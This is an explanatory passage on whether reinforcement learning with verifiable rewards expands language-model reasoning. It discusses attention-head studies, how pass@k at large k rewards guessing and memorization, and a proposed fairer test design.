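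Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced which attention heads (the separate attention units within a layer) affected a model's answers before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions brought many new heads into use, and most of them stayed. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, changed only a few heads and dropped those that didn't help earn rewards. Park and colleagues see this as one reason why reinforcement learning often stays within the base model's potential.

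However, the number of new heads is a poor measure of new capability. In the same experiments, supervised fine-tuning added the most heads but caused more new errors than it fixed. Disabling the supposed reasoning heads in a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 40 to 53.3 percent. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is four problems and may be due to chance. Either way, it gives little support to the idea that those heads were responsible for the model's reasoning.

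### How pass@k rewards lucky guesses

A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Competition problems are harder to guess, but AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model can often rule out most of them. If 50 plausible answers remain and the model picks one at random each time, it has a more than 99 percent chance of picking the right one at least once in 256 attempts.

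A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, so with enough unrestricted samples nearly any model would solve nearly any problem. A high pass@k at a very large k is therefore weak evidence of ability. A base model can look more broadly capable than one with further training simply because its guesses are more varied.

One remedy is to count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Xumeng Wen and colleagues did this in 2025, using a language model as the judge, and found that RLVR models stayed ahead on recent AIME problems even with many attempts. But the judge can make mistakes, and with hundreds of attempts, wrongly accepting a few is enough to change the result. Yue's group had also read some of the base models' rare successes and usually found at least one valid solution per problem, so guessing does not explain every case where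 a base model overtakes its RLVR version.

Memorization is another possible cause. Many of these experiments use Qwen models, one of which had memorized much of MATH-500. A base model that has memorized an answer may produce it once in 100 attempts without being able to work it out.

A better test of RLVR would use problems newer than the base model, with answers that are hard to guess, such as programs that must pass many hidden tests or proofs that Lean can check. The researchers would fix the largest k in advance and report which problems the model gained and lost, since equal totals can hide both. They would also train a second copy of the base model to imitate its own correct solutions, using as much compute as RLVR did. If that copy matches the RLVR model on the newly solved problems, reinforcement learning was only one way to make better use of what the base model could already do.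 If only the RLVR model solves them, and does so at several model sizes, the method has added something that sampling and imitation did not.
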